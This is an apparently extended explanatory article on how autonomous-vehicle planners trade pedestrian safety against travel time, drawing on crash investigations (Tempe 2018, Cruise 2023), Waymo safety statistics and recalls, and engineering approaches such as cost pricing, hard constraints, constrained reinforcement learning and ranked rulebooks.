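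These decisions show that both companies weigh speed against caution, as any company must for its cars to move. They don't show how heavily either company's software weights harm to a pedestrian. Tesla could have added the rolling stop as a separate rule without changing any collision penalty, and Waymo could have made its cars more assertive by improving their predictions of what other drivers will do.

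Even someone with access to a company's code might not find a number for how much importance its planner gives a pedestrian. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a research planner from Waabi that samples about 10,000 trajectories at a time and uses a neural network to estimate the value of each. Whatever importance the network gives a pedestrian is spread across its parameters, not stored in a single weight.

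The parked-car test would still work on such a system because it needs only the scores of whole trips, which is why Knox and colleagues suggest applying their checks to learned reward functions. A company could run the test on its own software and publish the indifference point without revealing the rest of its design.

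## How have self-driving cars harmed pedestrians, and how often?

In the two best-documented cases, a self-driving car harmed a pedestrian because its software misclassified her or got her position wrong. Neither car is known to have put a faster trip ahead of the pedestrian's safety. Such injuries appear to be rare at Waymo, which publishes detailed safety data. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271 million driverless miles, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance.

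### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

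| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
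| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's radar first detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's past positions. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal and treated them as stationary. So while Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

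The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have inferred from someone's speed that they were crossing the road, but only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way. It then planned to steer around her, but that plan failed 0.3 seconds later. A larger penalty for hitting people would not have fixed this, because when the predicted probability of a collision is near zero, the calculated risk is negligible however heavily the software weights the harm.

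### The one-second delay

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision, but it didn't brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency, defined as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or an increase in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human time to take over. The software didn't warn the human when the delay began.

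Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. This was a reasonable worry. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. But the delay put pedestrians at risk to prevent needless braking, and it depended on an alert human.

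After the second was up, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within Uber's limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. By a rough calculation, if the brakes had taken a quarter of a second to engage and then slowed the car at that rate, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, with roughly a fifth of the energy.

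A correct prediction a little earlier would probably have prevented the crash. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on braking.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system turned this off whenever it was driving the car. Uber and Volvo said that their radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

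The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only a second before impact. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The software was therefore only one of several failures, but Uber was relying on the employee to make up for limits it had built into the software.

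After the crash, Uber updated the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit. The taxi hit her too, and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the investigation. She survived with serious injuries.

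Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision, in which the other vehicle hit the woman, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car's sensors detected that collision, and the car slowed slightly just before it hit her itself.

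The dragging was a separate failure. CarExpert reported that the software mistook the impact for a side-on collision and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over makes sense after a light sideswipe, because it clears the road. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car pulled over because the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position.

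As in Tempe, a bigger penalty for injuring someone wouldn't have helped if the software put the chance that anyone was under the car at zero. Allowing for uncertainty would have helped. Suppose the software had put the chance that the woman was under the car at 1%, and the alternative to pulling over was to block the lane for ten minutes. Pulling over would then have made sense only if the software treated dragging her as less bad than 60,000 seconds of delay, or about 17 hours. When a car's sensors have just detected a pedestrian being knocked down in front of it, there is good reason to keep the car still until someone has checked underneath.

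California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

### Do detectors miss some pedestrians more often?

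Software can also fail to detect a pedestrian at all. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin.

In a larger test in 2023, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues labelled pedestrians in 8,311 street images by age, gender and skin tone, then ran eight detectors on the images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The first version of the paper also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, presents age as the main problem.

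The evidence about children is therefore stronger than the evidence about skin colour. A plausible explanation is that children look smaller to a camera. A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 25 metres appears about as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 40 metres. If a detector only recognises people above a certain size in the image, a car travelling at 50 km/h would detect the child about a second later than the adult.

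These tests used research detectors on single camera images. A real car gets many images of the same person as it approaches, so missing someone in one of them may not matter. Lidar and radar don't depend on skin colour, though a car that uses only cameras lacks that backup. Real crashes can't settle the question yet, because Waymo has had only seven pedestrian injury crashes, too few to detect a difference between groups unless it were enormous.

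### How one rule overrode another

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars were designed to follow this rule, but in autumn 2025 some of them stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its signals were still on.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars were designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

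Both rules were sensible and predated the update. The fault appeared only when engineers changed the predictions that the rules relied on. Checking each rule separately would not have revealed the fault, because the problem was which rule took priority when they conflicted.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, identified the cause in October and installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 cars, which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

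In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA was already investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

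Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the authorities act on it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

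NHTSA's finding is also hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period after was much longer. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if it made them less frequent. To tell whether it did, an outsider would need to know, for each period, how many incidents there were and how often the cars met stopped school buses.

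At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Even a correct rule with the right priority would have failed here, because the rule would have relied on the worker's wrong answer.

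Human drivers break this rule too, and five of them passed the same bus while it was stopped. Waymo says it considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. But a software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, unlike one driver's bad habit.

Waymo's cars have moved off too early with police officers as well as school buses. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars that might not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

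### How often do Waymo's cars injure people?

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table below includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo gives only rates and differences for the first two rows, so the counts there are approximate.

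| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

This works out at one pedestrian injury crash every 39 million miles, compared with one every 2.9 million miles for human drivers. Seven crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over that distance is about 3 to 14 crashes, which would be 85% to 97% fewer than for human drivers.

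The result has also been stable. Waymo reported 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes after 56.7 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reported 93% fewer after more than 220 million.

These figures measure the performance of the whole car, so they don't show how much weight its software gives to a pedestrian's injury. But a car that gave such injuries no weight, like one that optimises only travel time, would be very unlikely to have achieved these figures on busy city streets.

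### Where the human figure comes from

The human figure is an estimate, because people didn't drive the same trips for comparison. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the total miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways.

It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing San Francisco's robotaxis with an average American driver would overstate their relative risk.

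Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. Operators of driverless cars have to report every crash in which someone claims to be hurt, so without this adjustment human drivers would look safer than they are. The adjustment is probably the easiest part of the method to dispute, since the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. But removing it would cut the expected number of pedestrian crashes only from 93 to about 63, and the actual number, 7, would still be 89% lower.

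Airbag data are a useful check because Waymo does not adjust them for unreported crashes. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

The way crashes are counted can also easily distort comparisons like this. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo counts only its own cars' miles, so it has to compare its crash rate with the second figure. Using the first would make its cars look twice as dangerous as equally safe human drivers.

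### What critics and independent researchers have found

Waymo produced these figures itself. Its method has been peer-reviewed, and the company publishes the crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation, but an independent study is still valuable.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate.

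The institute's Austin result doesn't necessarily contradict Waymo's figure of 84% fewer injury crashes there. The institute included crashes that hurt nobody, and its data end before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public in 2025, so its Austin result is probably based on few miles of driving. Both studies found that Waymo's cars crash less overall, but the institute's result doesn't confirm the 93% figure for pedestrians.

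A more basic criticism is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A pedestrian might reasonably expect a robotaxi to match a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But if drunk, tired or distracted driving caused half of the 93 expected crashes, Waymo's 7 would still be about 85% below the remaining 46 or so.

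Older cars lack newer safety features, which could also make human drivers look worse. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared 25 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. They found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims, only slightly less than the 92% reduction they found against all human-driven cars.

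Quartz reports that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to country roads. The cities in the data also have little snow. Waymo hasn't been able to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which slightly lowers the overall injury figure because there are fewer people to hurt. This doesn't affect the pedestrian figure in the same way, since pedestrians are just as vulnerable to an empty car.

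### Near misses and dragging

Injury rates leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt no one. For example, the 12 citations for passing school buses did not affect Waymo's injury rate because none involved a collision.

Crash statistics also leave out near misses, which can be hard to judge. In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo car was moving off from a stop sign. Her father pushed a pushchair between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes he may have saved her life, but Waymo says its car had detected them both and had already stopped (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*).

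A count of injury crashes also doesn't show how a car behaves after it hits someone. The Cruise crash would have counted as one injury crash even if the car had stayed where it was instead of dragging the woman 20 feet. Waymo's separate figure for serious injuries helps, but it can't distinguish injuries caused by the first impact from those the car made worse afterwards.

### Other operators, and deaths

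Other companies in the United States also have to report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, but calculating a comparable rate also requires detailed mileage data. David Zuby, the insurance institute's chief research officer, has praised Waymo for publishing this information and said he hopes other companies will too.

Driving a short distance without hitting a pedestrian is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. None of the 37 incidents Uber had recorded across all its test locations involved a car hitting a pedestrian. But Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities injure a pedestrian only about once every 2.9 million miles, so even a car several times as dangerous could easily have driven that far without hitting anyone.

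Even Waymo, with its much greater mileage, says it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it groups them with serious injuries.

The distance needed is much longer for pedestrian deaths alone. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, when people drove some 3.2 trillion miles, or roughly one death every 430 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have killed 0.6 pedestrians on average over Waymo's 271 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a slightly better than even chance of killing none.

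Waymo would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. The distance could be shorter, because this estimate uses the national death rate, which includes motorways and country roads where few people walk. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would reach 1.3 billion in about five years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

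## Should harm to a person be a price or a limit?

Harm to a person should probably be a limit for large risks that no time saving could justify, and a price for the small risks that remain on every trip. Engineers have also tried ranked rules, which put harm to people above everything else. Any of these three methods can produce odd driving when used alone.

### What price would official figures give?

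The US Department of Transportation already adds deaths and delays together when it compares road projects. Its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values an hour of a traveller's time at $21.80 and a prevented death at $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars. It assumes the average car carries 1.52 people.

Economists call the $13.7 million the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, not what they would pay to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent an average of one death.

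With 1.52 people on board, an hour of a car's time is worth about $33. Dividing $13.7 million by that gives roughly 413,000 hours, so a planner that used the official values would count one death as equal to about 47 years of delay.

Not every collision is fatal. In the parked-cars example, the faster car hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted a formula to 202 American crashes. For an average adult and an average vehicle, it comes to:

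probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(3.28 − 0.123 × (v − 42.79)))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h. At 40 km/h the probability is about 2.6%, so the penalty for the collision should be 2.6% of 1.5 billion seconds, or about 39 million seconds. That is about 800 times the 48,000-second penalty at which the car in the example starts to slow down.

Including injuries roughly doubles the penalty, to about 80 million seconds, if all serious injuries count as incapacitating. In the same study, a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h has a 33% chance of serious injury or death, so about 30% of the people hit would survive with a serious injury. USDOT (2024) values an incapacitating injury at about $1.25 million, a little under a tenth of its value for a death.

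These inputs are rough. An older estimate from the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, puts the risk of death at 10% at only 23 mph (37 km/h), which would make the price for deaths about four times as high. Vehicle height may also matter. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 1.6% risk of death at 40 km/h for a passenger car of median height and 7.5% for a pickup truck, although the effect of height on deaths was not statistically significant.

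None of this changes the car's choice on the street of parked cars, because the price would have to be 800 times too high to make a difference there. The price does affect the choice where danger is rarer. At 39 million seconds per collision, the car would drive at 50 km/h if a pedestrian stepped out less than once in about 8 million passes. At 80 million seconds, the threshold is once in about 17 million passes.

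### Is it wrong to trade minutes for lives?

The best argument for treating harm as a price is that anyone who puts a car on the road already accepts some risk of hurting people in exchange for travel. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel, so a regulator who writes one also has to decide how much delay to accept.

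An explicit price also makes a car's decisions consistent. Without one, its software might accept a ten-second delay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk on one street but refuse a one-second delay to avoid the same risk on another. Moving some of the delay from the first street to the second would then make the car both quicker and safer. Knox and colleagues propose expressing driving rewards in money, which would make such mismatches easier to spot.

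The main argument against treating harm as a price is that enough small time savings can outweigh a death. One of USDOT's worked examples is a project that includes a bridge or underpass at a railway crossing, where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait an average of two minutes. USDOT values the lives saved at $9.59 million a year and the time saved at about $403,000 a year. But the value of the time saved grows with traffic. At about 34,000 cars a day, avoiding the two-minute waits would count for as much as preventing one death a year.

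Many people find that conclusion repugnant, since no driver loses more than a couple of minutes. A defender of pricing can reply that people accept similar trades for themselves whenever they take a drive they could have skipped. That reply is reasonable when the same people get the benefit and run the risk, but on the street of parked cars, the passengers save the 4.8 seconds and the pedestrian gets hit. The $137 in the earlier example was what people would pay to reduce their own risk, which is little guide to the risk they may impose on someone else. USDOT acknowledges that a project can leave some people worse off even when its total benefits exceed its costs. A single price per death does not settle how a car should divide risk among people.

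A price can also leave out some of what pedestrians lose if the planner counts only its passengers' time. Such a planner leaves out the time pedestrians spend walking or waiting, which USDOT values at $38.80 an hour in 2023 dollars, twice its figure for an ordinary personal trip. It also leaves out the benefit to pedestrians of slower traffic itself, which USDOT values at 10 cents per mile walked for each 1 mph reduction.

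Pricing harm precisely can have perverse effects. Gerdes and Thornton cite researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one wearing a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive. If cars did this routinely, wearing a helmet would make a motorcyclist more likely to be hit. Gerdes and Thornton also doubt that a car can know enough about the people around it to make such fine calculations worthwhile.

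### What if every move is forbidden?

A hard constraint rules out this kind of trade, but it can forbid every trajectory, in which case the robot stands still or has no instruction. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

A limit of zero risk would keep almost any car from moving. Planning software often models where a pedestrian might be in two seconds as a bell curve, which gets very low far from the centre but never reaches zero. Every trajectory past the pedestrian then has some probability of a collision, so a zero-risk limit would rule them all out.

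The limit therefore has to be above zero, but it is easy to set too high, because limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk. Even if the limit were a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone, a car that reached it every four seconds would hit someone about once every 1,100 hours. At 30 km/h, that is roughly once every 21,000 miles, whereas human drivers in Waymo's cities injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. The real rate would be lower, because the car would not reach the limit on most streets.

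A car can also freeze because of rules that have little to do with protecting people. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. When they made the lane boundaries hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and could not go on. It was safe for the moment, but the two together formed a bigger obstacle for everyone behind. With soft constraints, the car could pass on the left where the road allowed overtaking, or use the shoulder where the oncoming lane was too dangerous.

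A third way to run out of moves is to meet a danger too late. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, keep a car clear of other road users with a control barrier function, which turns a required distance into a limit on the car's movements at each moment. In a simple version, the car may use up its remaining margin only at a rate proportional to that margin:

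closing speed ≤ k × margin

Suppose k is 0.5 per second. The car may then approach at up to 10 metres a second when the margin is 20 metres, but only 2 when it is 4 metres. A car that obeys this limit never uses up the whole margin. But if someone steps out and cuts the margin from 20 metres to 4, the car has to slow from 10 metres a second to 2 instantly, which no brakes can do. Xiao and colleagues say that problems built this way easily become infeasible, especially once they include the limits of the car's controls.

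### Which duties should be constraints?

Gerdes and Thornton connect this engineering choice to moral philosophy. A cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges an action by its results. A constraint resembles deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the benefit of breaking them. They argue that a car needs both, and propose three duties as constraints, in order of priority:

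1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless that is the only way to obey the first rule.
3. Do not collide with anything else, unless that is the only way to obey the first two.

Gerdes and Thornton's rules refer to collisions rather than injuries because a car can predict collisions more easily. A car following these rules might therefore wreck a parked van to save someone from a bruise. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept that in return for cars that clearly put human life first.

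They would mostly let the car weigh traffic law against travel time, because people treat the law roughly that way. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van, and few expect a ticket for going slightly over the speed limit. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other drivers to stop fully, and those drivers often didn't. A car that treated every traffic rule as absolute would often get stuck. But the law also protects pedestrians, so it seems risky to treat all of it this way. For example, few parents would want a car to weigh the rule about stopping for a school bus against a delay.

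The scheme also depends on the software recognising who is in front of the car. Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, and for part of the approach it labelled her "other". A rule that gives pedestrians and cyclists top priority would have given her little protection during that time. Engineers could reduce this problem by making the software treat any unidentified moving object as a person until it has good evidence that the object isn't one.

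### Can training keep average harm below a limit?

Reinforcement learning usually puts harm into the reward as a penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, harm is kept separate from the reward, and the software tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained software this way on recorded traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. At each step, they calculated a harm score from the probability and severity of a collision for everyone on the road. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so they were repeated more often in training than ordinary ones. The trained network sets a target speed and a target position across the road, and conventional software calculates the steering and braking.

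Write J for the average total reward, D for the average total harm and η (eta) for the limit. The task is to make J as large as possible while keeping D at or below η. Li and Okhrin solve it by turning the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ (lambda):

maximise over behaviour, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J − λ(D − η)

The formula works like a game between two players. One picks the car's behaviour to make the score high, and the other picks λ to make it low. If harm is above the limit, D − η is positive, and the second player can make the score as low as it likes by raising λ. If harm is below the limit, the second player's best choice is to set λ to zero, leaving only J. The first player's best choice is therefore the highest-reward behaviour that stays within the limit. In training, the software alternates between improving the driving at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it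 if harm was above the limit and lowering it if harm was below.

For any given λ, the term λη is constant and doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so the car maximises J − λD, its reward minus a penalty for harm. The engineer sets the limit η, and training then finds λ, the size of the penalty per unit of harm.

On the street of parked cars, driving at 50 km/h takes 7.2 seconds and causes one collision in 10,000 passes, while driving at 30 km/h takes 12.0 seconds and causes none. Suppose the limit is one collision in 100,000 passes. If λ, the price of a collision, is below 48,000 seconds, the car always drives at 50 and causes ten times too many collisions, so λ goes up. If λ is above 48,000, the car always drives at 30 and leaves the allowance unused, so λ comes down. It settles at 48,000, where the two speeds score the same. The fastest way to meet the limit is to drive at 50 on one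 pass in ten and at 30 on the other nine, which takes 11.52 seconds per pass on average.

This λ can be compared with the official price. A car that meets a limit of one collision in 100,000 passes still gives up a collision's worth of safety for every 48,000 seconds it saves, whereas a collision is equivalent to at least 39 million seconds by USDOT's figures. Anyone who prefers limits to prices could use λ to check whether the limit is too loose.

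A limit on average harm can also allow serious harm in individual cases. In the example, the car drives slowly on nine passes out of ten, and a pedestrian who steps out is safe. On the tenth, the car hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h, yet the average still meets the limit. The nine slow passes do not make that person's injury any less severe. The same can happen within a single trip, because D adds up harm over time and many harmless minutes can offset one very dangerous second.

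If the limit of one in 100,000 applied to each pass separately, the car could never drive at 50 on this street. The "maximum acceptable risk" of Geisslinger and colleagues works this way, because it applies to each trajectory. But as the four-second example showed, the total risk can still grow when only the risk of each decision is limited, so it makes sense to limit both.

### How do ranked rules work?

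In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a system they used on cars at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome follows the rule completely and increases with the severity of the violation.

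The scores have degrees because a car sometimes has to break a rule. If a speed limit rule scored 0 for obeying and 1 for speeding, a car that had to exceed the limit for a moment couldn't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For harm, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then improves the score even when the car can't avoid hitting someone, because halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

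The planner treats one outcome as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which the first does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules are ranked in a single list, this is called lexicographic order, and the better outcome is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where the two differ.

Suppose the 1,500 kg car from the first section is travelling at 10 metres a second when a 75 kg man steps into the road 20 metres ahead. The oncoming lane is empty. The rulebook ranks avoiding harm first, keeping to the lane second and arrival time last.

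| Rule, in order of priority | Hold speed | Swerve | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy transferred to people | 3.4 kJ | 0 | 0 |
| Distance over the solid line | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Time to get past him | 2.0 s | 2.3 s | 8.0 s |

Holding speed does worse than stopping or swerving on the first rule, which concerns harm. Stopping and swerving tie on that rule, but stopping does better on the second, so it ranks first even though it takes nearly six seconds longer than swerving. Time would matter only if two trajectories tied on both rules, for example if the car could stop gently and then set off again either promptly or after a needless wait.

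If the road is icy and braking only halves the car's speed before it reaches him, the energy in the last column becomes about 0.85 kJ, so the rules favour swerving. If the oncoming lane is also full of cyclists whom the car would hit harder, the rules favour braking again, even though the car hits the man. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, so the planner can always choose a least bad option. In this respect, ranked rules do better than hard constraints.

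A rulebook can also leave some priorities open. If the example above put harm first but didn't rank the solid line against arrival time, swerving and stopping would both beat holding speed, but neither would beat the other. Censi and colleagues see this as useful because a regulator could fix the priorities that matter most, ideally after public debate, and leave manufacturers to settle the rest. They prove that settling an open priority or adding a new rule at the bottom preserves the existing preferences. A country could therefore add its own customs to an international rulebook without weakening the rule against harm.

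The top rule is still difficult to write, as the energy score shows. A car hitting a 25 kg child at 10 metres a second would transfer about 1.2 kJ, compared with 3.4 kJ for the man, because a lighter body takes up less energy at the same speed. Taken literally, the rule would make hitting the child count as about a third as bad. Censi and colleagues describe their examples as illustrations, and a real rulebook would need a better measure, such as the probability of serious injury for a person of that size.

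### What does a strict ranking do with tiny risks?

The table assumes that the planner knows what will happen. A real planner has only probabilities, and a strict ranking handles small ones badly.

Suppose the car's top rule is to minimise expected harm. Driving past the parked cars at 29 km/h instead of 30 takes an extra 0.4 seconds and might reduce the chance of injuring someone by one in ten billion. Under a strict ranking, the car has to slow down, because any improvement on the top rule outweighs any loss of time. The same reasoning then favours 28 over 29, and so on until the car is parked, which is the frozen robot again. A strict ranking therefore has the same effect as an infinite price on harm. In the terms Knox and colleagues use, the car's indifference point is 100%, so driving is better than staying parked only if the car never crashes.

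The usual remedy is a threshold, but not every threshold works. One option is to treat two trajectories as tied on harm if their risks differ by less than some tolerance. Take a tolerance of one in a million and three speeds:

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per million passes | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Time | 12 s | 10 s | 8 s |

Fast beats medium because their risks count as equal and fast is quicker. Medium beats slow for the same reason. But slow beats fast, because slow is safer by more than the tolerance. The planner's preferences are therefore circular, and its choice could depend on the order in which it compares the options.

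With a fixed floor, all three speeds can be ranked consistently. The harm rule scores zero for any risk up to one in a million and counts only the excess above that. Slow and medium tie at zero, ahead of fast at 0.6, and medium ranks above slow because it takes less time. *Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, scores a speed limit in a similar way, with no violation until the car exceeds it.

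Adding a floor turns the ranked rule into a limit that also determines what the car does when no option meets it. Its one remaining fault is that the car ignores any risk below the floor, so it would double a risk from 0.4 to 0.8 in a million to save a hundredth of a second.

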